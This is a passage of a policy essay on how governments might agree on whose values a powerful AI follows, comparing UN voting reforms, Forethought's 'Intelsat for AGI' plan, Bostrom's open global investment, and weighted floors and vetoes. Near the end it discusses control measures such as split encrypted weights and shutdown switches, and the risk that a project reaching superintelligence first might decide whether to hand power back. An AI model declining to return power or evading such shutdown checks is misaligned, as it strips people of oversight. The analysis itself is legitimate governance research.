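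Amending the Charter requires approval from two-thirds of the members, including all five countries with vetoes. Schwartzberg calculated that 33 of the 191 members at the time would gain voting weight and 158 would lose it, so at least 95 of those 158 would have had to support the change. He argued that they should, because holding 38% of the votes in a body with real power would be better for them than holding 83% in one with almost none. But a small state may reasonably prefer an Assembly that can't bind it. The five veto holders would give up even more, since his companion plan for the Security Council abolishes the veto.

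The peace campaigner Richard Hudson proposed a "binding triad" instead. An Assembly resolution would be binding if its supporters made up two-thirds of the states voting, had two-thirds of those states' population, and paid two-thirds of their contributions. If every member voted, no country could block a resolution alone. India and China could block one together, with 35% of the population, as could the United States and China, with 42% of the contributions, or any 65 states, however small. The triad would protect many more countries than the present veto does, but the United States would need allies to block a resolution.

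Hudson's plan also needs a Charter amendment. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017) suggests that the Assembly declare certain resolutions binding if two-thirds of the members voting approve them and those members represent at least half the world's population. That would avoid a formal veto of the reform, but powerful states could ignore the resolutions as they do now.

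A UN parliamentary assembly would add a chamber of representatives who need not vote as their governments wish. UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* quotes a plan for a directly elected chamber with seats roughly in line with population. Oughton's *Summary of Schwartzberg's Transforming the UN System* describes a more cautious first stage with 564 seats, of which the United States would have 57, China 55 and India 39, while 114 countries would have one each. The General Assembly could create an advisory version without amending the Charter, but it never has. Many governments have little reason to want a parliament with real elections, because it would let their citizens contradict them at the UN. Authoritarian governments that did not hold real elections would choose their countries' members themselves.

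### Why an AI's values are a harder case

Powerful states could accept being outvoted in these institutions partly because a defeat was rarely final. EU members can amend a law, and the United Kingdom left the union. Intelsat's members renegotiated its terms within a decade. The values chosen for an AI may be much harder to change, and a state might not be able to escape a powerful AI's reach. A government that would accept 40% of the votes on satellite contracts might therefore refuse 40% of the weight in an AI's values, or insist on a veto before anyone builds the system.

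Weights have been harder to change than the decisions made under them. The five countries that had UN Security Council vetoes in 1945 still have them, though the government in Beijing now holds China's seat and Russia holds the Soviet Union's. The IMF's members have failed for years to agree on how many votes China should have based on its economy. Whoever drafts an AI's values should expect the first set of weights to last, even if the text provides for a review.

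All of these bargains also gave votes to governments or to representatives chosen country by country. They suggest that powerful states would resist population weights that shifted power to rival governments. They are much weaker evidence about whether such states would agree to count every person's values equally if no rival government controlled the result.

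## Which rule powerful states might accept for an AI

Some supporters of CEV think governments would settle on equal weight for every living human because the rule is so simple. Negotiators who can't discuss everything tend to choose an option that stands out to all of them, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Once one party insists on including animals, another may want to include its ancestors, and a third may want extra weight for wealth. The talks could easily collapse, and the strongest party would then take what it could.

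A plain rule would also be easier to check. A government that signs an agreement needs to know that the AI really has the agreed value target, and the obvious way to check is to inspect the instructions its developers gave it. A secret deal full of exceptions would make this harder, but rules that count states would add little difficulty, because 193 weights fit on a few pages. Every rule also needs a procedure that turns people's minds or answers into values, which would be much harder to inspect.

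Negotiators might also have little time to agree on weights. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan for the United States to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI passes certain thresholds, and to call other countries together to draft treaties.

Sceptics expect a few powerful people, some of them speaking for nations, to strike an ad hoc deal that favours themselves. They know of no bargain in which the parties gave everyone in the world equal weight. Most democracies don't do this internally either, they argue, since governments seldom hold referendums and no country holds one before a nuclear strike. Supporters of equal weight reply that a nuclear strike leaves no time for a vote, whereas nobody has to choose an AI's values within minutes, and that much of the world already elects governments by equal votes.

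But governments may have come to share power because they needed people's work and taxes, and got more of both from people who were educated and fairly free. If so, an AI that did most of the work would remove part of their reason for sharing power. In the late 1990s American politicians predicted that trade would make China more democratic, but China grew rich while its government used new technology to watch and censor its people.

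The sceptics are right about the historical record, but the ad hoc deal they predict between a few leaders could fail because of how everyone else reacts. Governments and companies that expect to get little from it could race to build their own AI first.

### Who could defect

A commenter on Arbital's page uses this worry to argue against equal weights. If the purpose of including everyone is to avoid a fight, the natural approach is to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to abandon the deal and act alone. Equal weights instead drastically cut the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could start a rival project, and give it to billions of people who could not.

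Some simple arithmetic shows how much a potential defector might demand. Suppose a government believes that a race would end in disaster for everyone with probability q. If there is no disaster, it expects to win with probability p and get its way on everything, or to lose and get nothing. If it values influence in proportion to its share, s, it will accept a deal when

s ≥ (1 − q) × p

If an American government put q at 20% and p at 50%, it would want at least 40% of the weight. Under the person rule, Americans would get 4.2% of the weight. A government with these aims would accept that only if it thought a race had about a 92% chance of ending in disaster.

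The usual answer is that a powerful AI could create so much wealth that even a tiny share would be enough. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares owning 1,000 galaxies with owning ten solar systems, either of which would satisfy most personal wants many times over. If 4.2% of the weight gave the American government everything it wanted, accepting that share would be far better than a 40% chance of winning. The government would accept even if the wants that 4.2% could fully satisfy made up only 37% of what it cared about and it valued the rest in proportion to its share.

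The commenter on Arbital accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those aims can conflict no matter how large the total is. A private galaxy wouldn't satisfy a government that wants no religion persecuted anywhere, or one that wants no liberal revolution anywhere. Bostrom adds that some wants are positional, such as being the leading power, which only one country can be. He also doubts that the prospect of galaxies would seem realistic enough to reassure anyone during the race.

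I expect governments to have more of these aims than most of their citizens, since much of a foreign ministry's work concerns status and security against rivals. The argument from vast gains is therefore weakest for governments, whose consent matters most.

The formula overstates the problem in one way, by treating a country's share as the only support its aims have. Under the person rule, an American who opposes religious persecution has allies in India, Brazil and everywhere else. An aim that half of humanity shares gets half the weight, whatever the American share is. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues on related grounds for spreading power as widely as possible, if people can coordinate on a large scale. It warns against giving everyone full control of a separate slice of resources, because each person would then prefer that others provide what they all value. A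 single value target based on what people agree about would avoid some of that difficulty.

### What each government would gain or lose

American companies make the most capable AI systems, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. An agreement without the United States would therefore have little effect, and one without China would exclude a serious competitor.

The American government has reason to dislike every rule that gives weight to states. With equal weights, it would have 0.52%, the same as Tuvalu. Weighting states by population would raise its share to 4.2% but give the Chinese government 17.1%, which the American government would probably find harder to accept than its own small share. The person rule also gives Americans 4.2%, but it gives none of the Chinese people's weight to their government. That is an advantage for the American government, though it might still prefer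 a US-only project. Ordinary Americans should be less sure that a US-only project is better, because they might have little control over a secret government project.

China's leaders would do best under the population-scaled rule, as long as they reported China's position themselves. The person rule would give the Chinese people just as much weight, but it would be dangerous to their leaders, because the Communist Party would no longer report China's position and the resulting AI might well help citizens read banned books. If all states counted equally, China would lose nearly all its weight, though its leaders might hope to make up some of the loss through friendly governments.

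India has the most to gain from counting by population, which would give it 17.9% of the weight, while it has roughly 4% of the world economy. Its government can lose elections, so it should have less to fear from an AI that learns what Indians value, though some of its leaders might still prefer to speak for India themselves.

The EU's 27 members would have 14% of the weight if states counted equally and 5.4% if weight followed population, so European governments would give up a good deal under the person rule. They have accepted population weights in the EU's Council, but only among neighbours and alongside a requirement that enough member states agree. The person rule would also mean that their leaders no longer spoke for their countries on an AI's values, though they would stay in office.

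Russia would have a small share under all of these rules: 0.52% with equal weights, 1.4% under the square-root rule and 1.7% by population. Its nuclear weapons and its UN Security Council veto give it far more influence than any of those shares would, so a Russian government would probably ask for a veto here too. Russian citizens might prefer a 1.7% share that their government could not use on their behalf.

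Most small states would want equal weights, but most have little power to hold up a deal. The exceptions are countries that make something others need. The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. People in small states might reasonably accept a much smaller weight in return for firm protection of their territory and language.

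An authoritarian ruler deciding whether to sign would weigh his own prospects, and a fair share for his citizens might not help him. The deal could offer him wealth, immunity and a safe retirement, but he would have to believe the offer. Augusto Pinochet kept command of the army when he left Chile's presidency in 1990 and later became a senator for life, but British police arrested him in London in 1998. A promise that the AI will never remove a regime would reassure rulers more, but would be worse for their citizens. Refusing to sign is also dangerous for a ruler, since a rival's AI might remove him anyway.

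### What governments have said and voted for

In February 2025, about sixty countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, backed a statement on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. That July, the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Russia, called for a central UN role in governing AI and for respect for national sovereignty. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai.

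The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025, without a vote, to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. No more than two experts may share a nationality, so India has the same limit as Tuvalu. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

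In February 2026, 117 countries in the Assembly, including China, Russia and America's European allies, voted for the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against. In the same month, the United States and China both supported a voluntary declaration from a summit in New Delhi.

These positions follow the governments' interests fairly closely. China and Russia favour forums in which states are formally equal and stay out of one another's affairs, India wants developing countries included, and European governments support the UN process. The United States will join a voluntary declaration but not a body that might constrain it. These positions concern institutions such as panels and summits, not how much weight an AI should give to anyone's values. Voting for a scientific panel also commits a government to very little. The American opposition is more informative, because a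 government that objects to an advisory panel would presumably object much more strongly to having only 0.52% of the weight in a powerful AI's values.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan for a shared project, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is meant to work around that opposition. It proposes "Intelsat for AGI", a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train frontier models outside it. The note is a work in progress, and Forethought doesn't plan to continue this line of research.

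The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Later members, including companies, could buy another 23%. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which roughly means those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. These countries would share half of this equally and half in proportion to population, which combines the equal-state and population-scaled rules.

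If all 193 UN members qualified, the reserved equity would work out as follows.

| Country | From the equal half | From the population half | Total | Per person (Indian = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.026% | 0.89% | 0.92% | 1 |
| China | 0.026% | 0.86% | 0.88% | 1.0 |
| United States | 0.026% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 1.1 |
| Tuvalu | 0.026% | 0.000006% | 0.026% | 4,400 |

India would get about 35 times as much as Tuvalu, although it has about 157,000 times as many people. For both countries, this would mainly be a share of the profits. India would have to buy equity to influence decisions, because the draft treaty lists that influence as a benefit of membership, not of good standing, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the governing board.

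Under the reserve, the members who vote on whether a country is in good standing would also gain a little from deciding that it isn't. If China lost its good standing, India's part would rise from 0.92% to about 1.1%, and nearly everyone else's would rise too.

Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, which include fundamental changes to what the AI is aligned to, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block a change. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, which together have about 1% of the world's people, could block one.

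The founders' rule matters because the vote requirement alone might not restrain the United States. Companies can own equity but can't vote. If they bought the entire 23%, the United States would have about 68% of the remaining votes, or 78% if the reserved equity carried no votes either, so it could reach two-thirds by itself. If countries bought all of the 23% and every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly 15% more of the vote, which the other founders could only just supply. The requirement for two-thirds of the founders appears in Forethought's proposal but not in its draft treaty, which mentions only votes. The treaty would need to include that requirement to reliably check American control.

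Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founders, despite its importance for chips, to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could apply later as a non-founding member, under the name Chinese Taipei. China is not a founder either, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include it, but the plan encourages China to buy in. Even if China bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision alone. Taiwan's share of the reserve again depends partly on who counts as a state. It would get about 0.014% from the population half, and recognition would add another 0.026%.

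Fewer than one in ten people live in the founding countries, and Forethought calls the membership unjust to most of the world. It accepts this injustice because it thinks the likely alternative is an AI that the United States controls alone. The plan gives the United States money, talented staff and a secure supply of chips in return for limits on a few decisions. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build their own AI. Such threats are hard to imagine today, but Forethought thinks they could become plausible if governments believed AGI was close.

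The draft treaty leaves open whose values the AI would follow. It suggests that the constitution should not make the AI loyal to any one country or person, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. The founders could use the same procedure to require equal weight for every living person.

### Letting shareholders decide

Bostrom's plan, called open global investment, would leave AGI to one or more companies and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. Influence would then depend on money, whether the buyer was a person or a state.

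Almost half of the world's wealth belongs to the richest 1%. If everyone bought shares in proportion to their wealth, the average person in that group would have nearly 100 times the influence of the average person outside it. Bostrom concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence. He suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them and decide democratically how to vote, though a dictatorship's investment fund would have no reason to ask its citizens how to vote.

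Some shares could also carry far more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares carry one vote, class B shares carry ten, and class C shares carry 1,000. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest were class A, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Founders and other key parties might hold class C shares, so an apparently open market could leave control with very few people.

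Bostrom's main defence is a comparison with a project that the United States owns outright, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal amount and 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a US-only project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. This is a fair point against nationalisation, but it is a low standard, since the person rule would score 0.

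The plan has one advantage over the rules that count persons or states, which is that it can better give members of a rival country's elite a personal stake in the deal. A Chinese official could own shares while staying in office, and would then have something to lose from a conflict. Bostrom expects rivals to keep their own AI projects anyway, perhaps with less urgency. He also leaves the host government free to regulate the company, which in practice would give Washington a veto over what the company releases.

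Bostrom intends the plan for the period before superintelligence, and shareholders would not directly write the AI's intended values. But he expects their wishes to influence the company on matters besides profit. If the company later chose those values, the people with the most shares would start with the most influence over the choice.

### States sign while persons are counted

A treaty could let governments decide whether to sign while giving every person's values the same weight. The states strong enough to wreck the agreement are probably the United States, China and the main chip suppliers, and perhaps Russia. Each of them would have a veto before the agreement began, but no government would need a veto over the result.

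If each person counted equally, the US government could tell voters that no foreign government had gained control of the AI, and the Chinese government could accurately say that its citizens together had four times the weight of Americans. But the Chinese government would have to let an AI or foreign researchers learn what its citizens value without the police listening in, which may be the hardest term in the treaty for an authoritarian government to accept.

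Such governments would want something in return. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members promise outsiders in good standing not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. A treaty that took persons rather than states as the units of equal inclusion could include a similar promise, as long as the promise did not stop the AI from helping people leave their country or read what they like.

States also need assurance that whoever holds the AI won't change its target later. Forethought suggests encrypting the model and splitting it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. But if a single leader could use a switch alone, New Zealand would have a veto over the project and could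 threaten to use it whenever it wanted better terms.

These measures work only while people can still stop the AI or the project. In its companion note on world government, Forethought warns that a project that reached superintelligence far ahead of everyone else could decide whether to give power back. The signatories would therefore have to install and check the agreed target before any project gets that far ahead. Giving keys to countries other than the founders would also help. If only nine rich countries can enforce equal weight for persons, an Indian has to trust all nine, or at least a third of them, to do so.

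### A population share with a floor for each state

Small states might drop their demand for equal weights if each had a guaranteed minimum. Let f be the part of the total weight set aside for equal division among the 193 UN members. A state with a fraction P of those members' population then has

weight = (1 − f) × P + f / 193

Forethought's reserved equity uses this formula with f at one half. The table compares that with no floor and with a smaller one.

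| State or group | f = 0 | f = 10% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.9% | 16.2% | 9.2% |
| China | 17.1% | 15.5% | 8.8% |
| United States | 4.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| 27 EU states | 5.4% | 6.3% | 9.7% |
| Tuvalu | 0.00011% | 0.05% | 0.26% |

A 10% floor reduces the largest countries' weight by about a tenth and slightly increases the EU's. But even this modest floor gives a Tuvaluan about 500 times the weight of an American and restores a small reward for splitting a country in two.

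The population part could count each person's own values, while governments controlled only the floor. With f at 10%, authoritarian governments would then control about 5% of the total, compared with 74% under the population-scaled rule if every government reported for its country. Giving them 5% might be acceptable if it got them to sign, but I doubt that the larger ones would sign for so little, since Beijing would control only 0.05% of the total.

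A floor gives nobody a veto, so it is easier for powerful states to grant than a veto would be, but it is less useful to a small people whose neighbours all want its fishing grounds. It is also fairly easy to make credible, since anyone can check the numbers if the signatories publish them. The greater risk is that a junta takes over a country and gains control of the country's floor.

### A check by states on the result

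Yudkowsky's CEV proposal includes a different kind of veto, in which the contributors vote yes or no on the result. If they reject both the main extrapolation and the fallback version, the AI shuts down safely.

In Arbital's version, the AI works out what the contributors would say if they were better informed and had no strategic motives, such as rejecting an acceptable result because they expect to like the fallback more. They are supposed to reject a result only if it is too horrible to allow.

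States could take the contributors' place. If their votes were weighted by contribution, as in Arbital's version, a United States that supplied 52% of the money could decide the matter alone. Giving each signatory one vote would spread the veto more widely, but if each state had an independent 5% chance of refusing even a good result, the chance that at least one would block it would rise quickly with the number of vetoes.

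| States that vote | Approval needed | Chance that a good result passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 77% |
| 9 | All | 63% |
| 9 | Six | 99.9% |
| 193 | All | 0.005% |

In practice, states' refusals would not be independent, since allies often agree, but a veto for every state would still almost certainly stop the AI from doing anything. A two-thirds requirement is much less likely to do that, but no single government could then be sure of protecting itself, and a nuclear power would want that assurance.

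It also matters who votes for a state. Officials could threaten to reject every result unless the other states granted them concessions beforehand, and no treaty can remove that strategic motive. Arbital suggests having one volunteer look at the result and send only a yes or a no, perhaps from a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody can learn the details and try to improve them. A group of envoys could work under similar secrecy. That would prevent them from editing the result, but their governments could still agree in advance on concessions in exchange for a yes.

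The AI could instead base each state's vote on its citizens' extrapolated volitions. This would be closer to Yudkowsky's idea and would remove the bluffing. But it would also take the veto away from the rulers, and the veto is meant to get them to sign.

A narrower check might partly satisfy both groups. A state could refuse the result only on grounds listed in the treaty, such as the loss of its territory or the suppression of its people's language. This would protect Icelanders from a hostile majority without letting Iceland, Russia or the United States reject a result merely to get more. Someone would still have to judge whether a refusal was valid, and the signatories would have to agree on that judge before any of them saw the result.
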